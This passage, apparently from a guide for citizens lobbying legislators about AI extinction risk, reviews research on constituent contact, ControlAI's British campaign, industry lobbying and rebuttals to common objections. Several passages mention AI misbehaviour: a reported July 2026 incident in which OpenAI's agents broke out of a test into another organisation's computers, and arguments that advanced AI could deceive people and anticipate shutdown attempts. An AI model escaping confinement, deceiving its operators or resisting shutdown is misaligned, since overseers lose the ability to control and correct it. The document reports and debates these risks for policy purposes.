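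Residents also have to get an appointment. When Michelle Chin and colleagues asked 69 congressional schedulers and senior staffers to fill in a mock diary, constituents had a clear advantage over other people, and links to a political fundraising committee made no significant difference. But in a test with real requests, Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and described the attendees as either "local constituents" or "local campaign donors". Senior policymakers made themselves available to the donors three to four times as often, according to Magee.

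Race affects responses too. In another experiment that Magee describes, state legislators answered 60.5% of emails signed with a typically white name and 55.3% of identical requests signed with a typically Black one. In *Getting a High Heel in the Door*, Wiener found that female state legislators were twice as likely as male ones to respond to a meeting request from a women's issue group. Whether a legislator responds to a letter about AI may therefore depend partly on who sends it.

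### From a state bill to a national decision about AI

The first obstacle to applying the state results to Congress is the volume of mail. A House member represents about 760,000 people, so matching New Hampshire's one email per thousand residents would take about 760 emails to each member. House offices typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013 and probably receive more now. Three emails would go unnoticed among that many, but 760 about one bill in one week would certainly put the bill in the office's mail report.

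*Writing Your Representatives* tries to estimate how many messages it would take to change the outcome of a vote. It starts from effects smaller than those in the two experiments, works out a change in votes per message, and multiplies this by the number of legislators and the chance that a small shift would tip a vote. Its median estimate is 17,000 messages for Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million for Congress, with a plausible range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million. The figure for Congress is Michigan's scaled up by population and then doubled, because issues in Congress get more attention.

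The model assumes that every message is equally useful. That assumption needs changing, because in Michigan the first 22 calls seemed to produce the entire effect. If that also holds in Congress, the number of offices that hear from constituents matters much more than the total number of messages, and the estimate of 2.2 million means very little.

Party loyalty is a bigger obstacle than a low volume of letters. In every district in Abernathy's sample, at least 65.8% of survey respondents opposed Republican congressman Paul Ryan's 2011 budget plan, but slightly more than half of the members voted for it. The Republican leadership supported the plan, and committee chairs were especially likely to vote against their districts on it. Such lopsided opinion did not change those votes, so a few more letters would hardly have done so.

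Public opinion can fail to move Congress even when a vote gets a lot of attention. In *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade?*, Lee, Pomirchy and Schonfeld tracked members' positions on the North American Free Trade Agreement before the House voted on it in November 1993. They found no sign that members shifted with opinion in their constituencies, and their qualitative evidence suggested that interest groups mattered more. Other research, which Abernathy reviews, finds that members generally follow their constituents more closely on prominent issues, because voters are more likely to notice what members do. These findings are compatible. A member may follow local opinion on a well-known issue and still learn nothing new about it from another phone call.

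Matsusaka (2025) offers another explanation for why legislators vote as their constituents would. He compared legislators' votes on particular laws with the results in their own districts when the same laws went to a referendum. The evidence mostly supported the view that voters are represented because they elect people who already share their outlook, and gave little support to the view that legislators follow voters for fear of losing the next election. If he is right, a constituent who hints that AI could change their vote has less leverage than it might seem, and a legislator already inclined to caution is a better prospect.

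Advocates who pay for calls to Congress face similar limits. The political scientist Matt Grossmann told the Washington Examiner's *Off the Hook* that no number of calls would have turned Republicans against tax cuts. He thinks grassroots pressure can make more difference when an issue is obscure and relates to constituents' interests, and when nearly all the callers are on one side. Campaigns often use such pressure to influence a minor committee vote or persuade one member to co-sponsor a bill.

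AI meets some of these conditions. Most members have not taken a position on loss of control, and voters in both parties worry about the pace of development. A request for a hearing question about loss of control would resemble Michigan's bullying bill much more than a vote on tax cuts. The same would not be true of a bill to ban superintelligence, because companies, party leaders and the press would all have strong views on it.

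These experiments also didn't test warnings about an unfamiliar danger. Legislators in Michigan already knew that bullying happened and harmed children, so they only had to learn that some constituents wanted a law against it. Someone who warns about extinction is asking a legislator to accept a disputed claim about the future and then act on it. Evidence that voters care can help persuade the legislator to act, but twenty phone calls probably wouldn't make the claim itself more believable.

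There is even less evidence from Britain. Researchers worked with People's Vote, which campaigned against Brexit, on a field experiment that LSE describes as the first large published test of using email lists to get supporters to lobby legislators. It mainly tested whether supporters would write, rather than whether MPs changed their votes in response. Because of party whips, a constituent in Britain may have a better chance of changing what an MP says or signs than how the MP votes.

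### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

The fullest record of an attempt to persuade legislators about extinction risk comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. It began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no contacts among them. Its staff brief politicians one at a time and ask them to sign a statement. It also gives members of the public online tools for writing to their representatives.

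By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, according to an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author published online. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The British campaign had about three full-time staff, who held more than 160 meetings. Among politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting, about 48.5% signed afterwards.

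The evaluation has a conflict of interest, which it declares at the start. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft, and the evaluation ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money. Outsiders can easily check the number of signatories, since the point of signing is to take a public position, but the success rate of meetings and the effect of emails are much harder to check.

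The statement is milder than the campaign behind it. On extinction, it says only that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company leaders have called for the risk to be a global priority, which an MP can accept as fact without agreeing with them. It says directly that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and it asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but does not ask for a ban. lgonza describes the signatories as recognising extinction risk, but an MP could sign because of the security argument, or because the government had already promised to regulate.

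Legislators' behaviour did change, however. Before the campaign, lgonza could find only one sitting legislator anywhere, Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement about extinction from AI. It is very unlikely that 125 British politicians would have signed this one if nobody had approached them. The record can't show how many of them changed their minds and how many already had doubts about AI and were glad of a chance to say so.

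Camp and colleagues' experiment shows why a comparison group matters. If they had counted only the legislators whom the veteran briefed, they could have reported that he won support for 13.5% of his bills. The comparison group showed that he had probably won none. ControlAI has no comparison group, but it could create one by listing MPs who have not signed, inviting a random half to a briefing this year and the rest next year, and counting signatures in both halves before the second round of invitations.

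### What the emails achieved

ControlAI's British subscribers also sent their representatives more than 10,000 emails. lgonza estimates that these emails alone led 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign, or roughly one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. About half of the meetings with parliamentarians who had not yet signed led to a signature.

Politicians who find the whole subject absurd are likely to decline a meeting, but they still receive emails. This difference means we can't conclude that a meeting is worth 500 or 1,000 emails. Andrea (2026), one of ControlAI's leaders, explains in its annual report that the organization began by contacting all British lawmakers. lgonza puts the 125 signatories at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, so the success rate among everyone the campaign tried to reach is far below 48.5%.

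The comparison is further complicated because nearly half of the Westminster signatories are members of the Lords, who have no constituents and can be briefed but not reached by an email to "your MP". Many of the 10,000 emails probably also went to the same MPs, so the campaign may have had far fewer than 10,000 separate chances to persuade an MP.

The two routes also overlap. An MP who has had a dozen emails about superintelligence may be more willing to accept a briefing, and the signature that follows would be credited to the meeting. Some signatures may also have come by other routes. Even if all 160 meetings had been with politicians who had not yet signed, a rate of 48.5% would have produced only about 78 signatures. Several dozen politicians therefore probably signed without a meeting or before one began, and the evaluation attributes only a few of those signatures to constituents'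 emails.

The gap looks much smaller when measured in hours spent. Sending a prewritten letter takes about two minutes, according to *Writing Your Representatives*. At that rate, 10,000 emails took about 330 hours, or between 33 and 67 hours for each signature. Three staff working full time for 16 months would work about 7,200 hours, or 58 for each of the 125 signatures. This calculation is very rough, because it leaves out the work of building the mailing list and the extra time some people spent writing their own letters, and it divides all of the staff's time among all of the signatures. But it gives no reason to think the people who sent emails were wasting their time.

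A constituent's visit to an MP differs from both routes, and nobody has measured how often it works. The visitor would have the advantage of living in the constituency, which seemed to matter in Michigan, and could answer the MP's questions, as ControlAI's staff can in their briefings. But the visitor would have less practice, with perhaps one such conversation a year, while the staff have had well over a hundred.

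ControlAI has reported much activity in the United States but few results that can be compared with the British ones. Andrea counted more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers from more than 30,000 people, or about five each. On the page about its American work, ControlAI reports a higher total of more than 195,000 messages, along with over 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff. It does not say there how many members changed their position or backed a bill as a result.

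### Comparing ControlAI with the Big Ask and other campaigns

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and places it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. That ranking depends on whom one counts. ControlAI's total of 125 includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, while the totals for some of the other campaigns include only MPs. The table below uses lgonza's figures but counts only MPs, assuming that half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories sit in the Commons.

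| Campaign and launch year | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament | What they supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 | About 3 | Statement on superintelligence and regulation |
| Zero Hour (2020) | 192 | About 5.5 years | 2.9 | 1–2 | Climate and Nature Bill |
| People's Pledge (2011) | 87 | About 12 months | 7.3 | 3–5 | Referendum on the European Union |
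| The Big Ask (2005) | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 | Motion calling for a climate law |

On this measure ControlAI recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two, but it had the hardest subject. Zero Hour began after Parliament had adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and polls showing 61% support for a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days. Hardly any MPs had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI started. Matching Zero Hour's pace in those conditions is a good result, but more modest than the evaluation describes.

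The Big Ask is the most useful comparison for ordinary citizens because it centred on letters from the public. The environmental group Friends of the Earth launched the campaign with the musician Thom Yorke in May 2005 to demand a law requiring the government to cut emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined the coalition. In all, 412 MPs, or 64% of the House, signed an Early Day Motion, a kind of petition that MPs can sign but the House seldom debates. The government announced a Climate Change Bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in November 2008.

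That works out at about 485 letter-writers per MP who signed, compared with ControlAI's 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature. The first figure counts people while the second counts messages, and the Big Ask figure attributes every signature to letters, including those that Friends of the Earth's lobbyists won in person. Signing an Early Day Motion also commits an MP to very little. Still, the Big Ask shows that mass letter-writing can help get a new kind of law through Parliament, since no country had passed a binding national climate law before.

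It had considerable advantages, however. Friends of the Earth had between 120 and 150 staff, and by 2005 most politicians accepted that climate change was real, so letter-writers could concentrate on demanding a law. People who write about extinction risk are still trying to show that there is a problem. Large numbers of supporters don't guarantee much either. Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote collected 223,737 pledges from voters in about a year, and its supporters sent 10,315 emails to election candidates, but lgonza found that the project had only a modest effect on direct engagement with politicians.

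### Industry access and the distance from a signature to a law

AI companies were lobbying the British government throughout ControlAI's campaign, mostly at a higher level than ControlAI. Official records from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 show 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, according to lgonza. Of these, 314, or about five a week, were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy. The department met Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind 37 times, and all organisations outside the industry combined 28 times. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister across all departments.

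These figures are a minimum, because ministers do not have to disclose informal contact and MPs do not have to disclose their meetings. They are also not directly comparable, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, who are easier to meet and have less power. The government controls most of what Parliament votes on, and the people who write its bills hear from the industry almost nine times as often as from anyone else. However, ministers have good reasons to talk to the companies they may regulate, and a meeting does not prove influence.

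Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2023) studied 647 votes in the US House of Representatives between 2005 and 2018. The more money members had received from interest groups opposed to their constituents' preferred position, the more likely they were to vote against that position. This link was significantly stronger when natural disasters or mass shootings drew media attention away from politics. The study does not cover AI, but it suggests that constituents can weaken the effect of an industry's money by continuing to watch a vote and getting a local newspaper to report it.

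Signatures have so far led to debates but no law. The Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk, and a committee approved another in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss subjects without voting on legislation. In March 2026, 11 MPs from three parties sponsored an amendment that would let ministers order AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it when lgonza's evaluation appeared. About 46 MPs, roughly 7% of the House, had signed ControlAI's statement.

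Even committed supporters in a legislature may not be enough to change policy. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's whips to vote for a referendum on the European Union. They lost, and the referendum took place almost five years later, after a general election. Elections can also remove supporters. The Conservative Environment Network spent 15 years building a group of more than 130 MPs, but the group had only 49 after the 2024 election.

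## Why warnings of AI catastrophe are dismissed, and how to answer

By May 2026, about nine in ten British parliamentarians had not signed ControlAI's statement on superintelligence. Their reasons could range from lack of time to a considered objection, and a visitor may never learn which. While briefing lawmakers for ControlAI, leticiagarcia found that politicians rarely tell a guest that an idea is stupid (*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, 2025).

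Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked members of the American public whether they agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and why. Of those surveyed, 31.2% disagreed. Their most common reason, given in 36% of their comments, was that other problems matter more. Another 23.4% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% that it was not a threat yet. Fewer said that people would always control AI (8.8%), that its benefits mattered (8.8%) or that it was not capable of such harm (5%). Only 2.9% mentioned science fiction.

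The statement ranks AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which probably encouraged the most common answer. Someone who rejects that ranking may still want action on AI. The researchers warned that people do not always know their real reasons. The study's themes did not include companies' motives or China, which now dominate the argument in Washington.

### "It is science fiction"

In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng joked that "worrying about AI today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", a line the physicist Max Tegmark quoted in his TIME essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. Many staffers still judge AI by what they have seen it do. One told leticiagarcia that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

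A more serious version of the objection is that superintelligence is a confused idea. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the usual conception of it incoherent, and expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI far more advanced than today's. A columnist argues in ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* that speed, recall, reasoning and sound judgement are different abilities, so it may be a mistake to treat intelligence as one quantity that goes up.

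A citizen can warn about loss of control without relying on a theory of intelligence, because the warning requires only a system that pursues something its developers did not intend and that people cannot stop. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another organisation's computers. A citizen who mentions this incident should add that it did not show that AI could overpower humanity.

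Other people accept that such a system could exist but expect to be able to switch it off. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that humans would notice the danger and turn the computers off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) agrees that people can intervene before anyone builds a superintelligence, but doubts that they could afterwards, because a system that far outperforms humans at planning and persuasion would probably anticipate the attempt. That reply assumes the abilities that Narayanan and Kapoor question, so it will not persuade someone who shares their doubts. But Pinker's advice is very close to what ControlAI is asking for.

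Some objections rest on misunderstandings. AI does not need to be conscious or hostile to deceive people, since deception can be the most effective way to reach a goal. It can also do damage through computer networks without a body. A citizen can explain each point in one sentence, but has to concede that superintelligence does not exist and that nobody has observed the steps between today's failures and human extinction.

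### "Companies are hyping their products, or want rules that suit them"

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, thinks the warnings are a business strategy. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies talk about future catastrophes, which makes present harms seem small and the companies seem indispensable. He contrasts them with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by asking for more research into the harm their products were already doing. He also points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it.

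Warnings of AI catastrophe did not originate as company marketing, although companies do gain attention and perhaps investment from describing their products as immensely powerful. The statistician I. J. Good described a runaway "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the dangers of superintelligence in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Hinton left Google partly to speak freely about the risks, and some employees have given up valuable shares to do the same. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted to advertise the danger.

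David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI and now co-chair of his science and technology council, accuses Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. On a podcast in May 2025, he did list AI growing beyond human control among "legitimate things to worry about", but said people were hyping it far beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

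On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks replied that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

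This argument is economically sound. If an audit costs $5 million, a company worth hundreds of billions can easily absorb it, while a start-up with $10 million in the bank may close. Whether Sacks is right about a particular law therefore depends largely on whom it covers. A rule that applied only to the few companies training the most powerful systems would exempt nearly all small businesses. But it would still make it harder for a start-up to grow into a competitor, and it would not cover smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which also worry some safety advocates.

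Sacks has also argued that the companies could slow down on their own. "So go ahead and pace the frontier," he wrote in September, in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. But a company that waits alone may fall behind its competitors, which is why Amodei wants a legal requirement.

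Sacks prefers to discipline companies through product liability, which makes them pay for the harm their products cause. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Europe has also chosen this approach, with strict rules that take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability has an advantage over audits because a small company with a harmless product pays little. But it works badly for the largest disasters, because the damage from an engineered pandemic could exceed a company's total assets, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue.

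A citizen can warn about AI risk without defending AI companies. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argues that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. A citizen who takes this position can tell a legislator that distrust of AI companies is a reason for outsiders to check their work. The citizen should concede that the companies have billions of dollars at stake, and that a badly designed safety law could protect the largest of them from competition.

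### "It distracts from harms happening now"

Among people who favour regulating AI, the objection citizens will hear most often is probably that warnings of catastrophe distract from more immediate risks. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took a similar view in its report on large language models. It considered fears of human extinction exaggerated, thought such a danger highly unlikely to appear within a decade, and urged the government not to let the subject distract it from opportunities and more immediate risks. By May 2026, however, more than 40 members of the Lords had signed ControlAI's statement.

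The objection is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The fourth read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the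 later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many tests. Researchers usually look for a figure below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted probability |
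|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
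| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted people, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. In most of the comparisons they rose slightly, usually by too little to rule out chance. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would have less impact, a result that just missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result, so it may have been a fluke, but it is the only finding here that supports the critics.

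Hoes and Gilardi conclude in their summary that the headlines raised concern about catastrophe "without diminishing" worry about present harms. Elsewhere they describe the effects on views of immediate harms as mixed, which is more accurate. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. An advocate can fairly say that the experiments found no consistent sign that the headlines distracted the public from present harms.

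These findings don't show that the same is true of legislators. The participants read five headlines once and answered straight away. People taking a survey can also worry about two things without giving anything up, while a committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend the same afternoon on deepfakes. MPs' small staffs are already stretched, and leticiagarcia found that hardly any office had someone with time to research AI. No experiment has measured what legislators drop when they take up extinction risk.

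Political examples both support and undercut the claim that warnings of extinction are a diversion. Kayser-Bril notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023 and praised voluntary rules for AI companies in the same speech. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril sees this as evidence of a successful diversion, although the order of events does not prove that one caused the other. Swoboda and colleagues offer California as a counterexample. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

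Swoboda and colleagues conclude that there is weak evidence that warnings of catastrophe distract from AI's present harms, but accept that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, might do little to prevent loss of control. Other measures help with both problems. Independent testers can look for discrimination and for attempts to evade oversight, and a duty to report serious incidents can cover a biased hiring system as well as an escaped AI agent.

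A citizen might therefore tell a legislator which present harm they also care about and how the same measure would help with it. They should not suggest that deepfakes or lost jobs are trivial by comparison, which young people in particular may take badly. In the Rethink Priorities study, 43.3% of the younger half of those who disagreed with the statement said other problems were more important, compared with 27.8% of the older half.

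### "The campaign is astroturf, or a few rich people are paying for it"

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 100 million views within a day. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson suspected a coordinated campaign. His Townhall column, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), pointed out that the first three accounts to promote the post belonged to people running groups with money from a fund that directs donations by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Another early investor, Dustin Moskovitz, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy, according to the column. "The people who own Anthropic also fund the movement demanding that Anthropic be regulated," it reads. Erickson disclosed at the end that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot,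 had written nearly all of the column.

Reporters have pursued the same connections. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) found that allies of the company back organisations that warn about AI. *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026) reports that ControlAI's only publicly named funder led an early round of investment in Anthropic. The article is hostile to ControlAI, and its author has since withdrawn the claim in the title. ControlAI wrote a British bill to ban superintelligence, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced in September, but only advised on a similar American one. Sobel thanked ControlAI in the Commons, but neither bill's sponsors mentioned its role in their press materials.

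The money does come from a fairly small group, and some of the donors would profit if Anthropic did well. A citizen should concede this. But it does not establish astroturfing, which means passing off a paid or centrally run campaign as a spontaneous one. Erickson's evidence shows who funded the groups that spread Coxon's message, but not that anyone paid Coxon to write it or paid millions of people to read it. Erickson also cites a sample in which 76% of the accounts that reposted the message were foreign, which is not very surprising on a platform with users all over the world.

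Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* defends the movement as genuine by arguing that if money could buy 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a much better image. But attention alone does not prove that a movement is genuine, since paid promotion can start something that then spreads by itself. Independent polls are better evidence. Tallinn and Moskovitz did not choose the respondents who said in the Associated Press-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast, although years of publicity may have influenced their views.

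Opponents of regulation have done much the same thing. Build American AI, a group with funding from an industry-backed political committee, claims more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. It spent $500,000 to $600,000 on adverts to collect their names, about a dollar each, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Marketing agencies working for the group also offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. On the other side, Public First Action presents itself as a campaign against "Big Tech", but its only disclosed donor is Anthropic. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

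Legislators' staff have good reason to be suspicious, and they already doubt that constituents know about the form messages sent in their names. The simplest answer is for constituents to disclose any connections to advocacy groups before anyone asks. A person who used ControlAI's website to find their MP, or who first heard about the issue from one of its videos, loses nothing by mentioning it. They can then add, if it is true, that nobody is paying them and that they wrote the letter themselves. If a volunteer hides a connection and a staffer later finds it online, that will confirm the staffer's suspicion.

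### "Experts disagree, and past alarms were wrong"

Experts disagree more deeply about extinction than about most other AI questions. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show about technology, and paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one on the same subject. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, compared with 36.9% on jobs and 25.7% on human relationships.

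Guests on one podcast rarely disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun, a leading sceptic, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks catastrophe almost certain, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. They differ over how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure. These guests do not represent the whole field, but their agreement about current facts may explain why another news story about a misbehaving chatbot seldom changes a sceptic's mind.

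Past alarms are another reason for doubt. The ITWeb columnist compares talk of superintelligence to the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, when some people predicted an apocalypse that did not happen. But the fault was real, and engineers worked hard to fix it, so the alarm may have been excessive or it may have prompted the repairs that prevented serious failures. The fault also had an identifiable cause and a known repair, which loss of control over AI does not yet have.

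The philosopher Huw Price thinks that disagreement among experts is a reason to take the danger seriously. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues that wrongly dismissing a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly investigating one, so the worse the possible outcome, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. On this view, anyone who wants to set aside extinction risk has to be extremely confident that it won't happen, and no one can reasonably be that confident while leading scientists in the field disagree.

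Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the seals on the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. For comparison, Price puts the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight at roughly 1 in 10 million.

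An obvious objection is that anyone could use this reasoning to stop anything by inventing a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts the point for tiny probabilities, but notes that the estimates for AI are far from tiny. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. But those estimates are informed guesses, whereas the aircraft accident rate comes from counting accidents, so a citizen should not present the two as the same kind of number.

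Price's argument shows that governments should investigate the danger, which is less than some campaigners want. It doesn't show that governments should adopt any particular remedy, because remedies can do harm too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology, one that changes society over decades as electricity did.

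They have since developed this into the most considered alternative to the warning. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. AI might soon design drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They criticise company leaders for ignoring such bottlenecks, and say that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake when they treat slowing AI down as the main way to keep people safe. Kapoor and colleagues instead prioritise resilience, a society's ability to withstand attacks and failures.

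They do not dismiss the possibility that AI will begin to automate AI research, and are testing for it. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended work and its performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly.

The main dispute is whether the bottlenecks would restrain an out-of-control AI system. Slow hospitals and cautious regulators delay uses of AI that need people's cooperation. A system that breaks into computers or deceives its operators does not need that cooperation, just as OpenAI's agents did not need Hugging Face to adopt them. However, secure computers and good defences against disease would make a society harder for such a system to damage, which is part of the case for resilience.

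A legislator who holds this view has not dismissed the warning, and a constituent should not treat them as if they had. Both can support gathering better evidence about what AI can do and building stronger defences, even if they disagree about a ban. The constituent should also admit that they cannot settle a dispute that divides leading scientists, but they can reasonably ask how sure the legislator would need to be before deciding to do nothing.

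### "One legislator, or one country, can do nothing"

President Trump has urged companies to keep developing AI so that the United States stays ahead of China. Sacks told CBS News in September, "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. The argument is strong because it applies even to people who fear superintelligence. If the technology is dangerous wherever it appears, and China continues, an American pause would give up the lead without removing the danger. Britain has even less power to prevent development elsewhere.

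ControlAI accepts part of this. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, told TIME that "a national bill does not solve the international problem". The group's supporters want countries to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a worldwide agreement. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join one, and nobody can show that he is wrong. However, people outside the West also worry about extinction, and several professors at Chinese universities signed the 2023 statement.

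Sacks's position leaves more room for slowing down than his remark to CBS suggests. In the same few days, he told OpenAI and Anthropic to go ahead and slow down, because they were so far in front that they set the pace for everyone. If these two companies can safely slow down by choice, the United States can accept some delay and still stay ahead of China. It does not follow that the country would stay ahead during a long pause, or one that covered every developer.

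Most of what a legislator can do would not slow American companies much. Without China's consent, a committee can ask a company what it would do if an AI agent escaped, and a government can require companies to report such incidents. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases don't need China's consent either, and they would also protect the country from dangerous AI built abroad. Even a treaty has to start with governments that ask for one. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea in November.

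Some politicians doubt their power for other reasons. One asked leticiagarcia's team how anyone could manage AI when governments had failed even to remove videos of suicides from the internet. She answered that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so legislators should act before then. Another politician was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. She suggests asking in response whether boards always prevent harm.

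A constituent should concede that a backbencher's speech will not stop a company in California, let alone one in Beijing, and that an international agreement may never come. They can still ask for something within the backbencher's power. The MPs who signed the Big Ask campaign's motion could not control emissions in China either, but Britain passed a climate law.

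## How talk of extinction affects belief and support

A citizen who can answer the usual objections still has to decide whether to mention extinction and how much to say about it. Campaigners disagree about this, partly because they measure success in different ways. Attention, belief in the risk, trust in the speaker and willingness to act are separate outcomes, and a message that improves one can damage another. A warning can get plenty of attention from people who don't believe it. A legislator can believe the warning but distrust the person who gives it, or trust the person and still do nothing.

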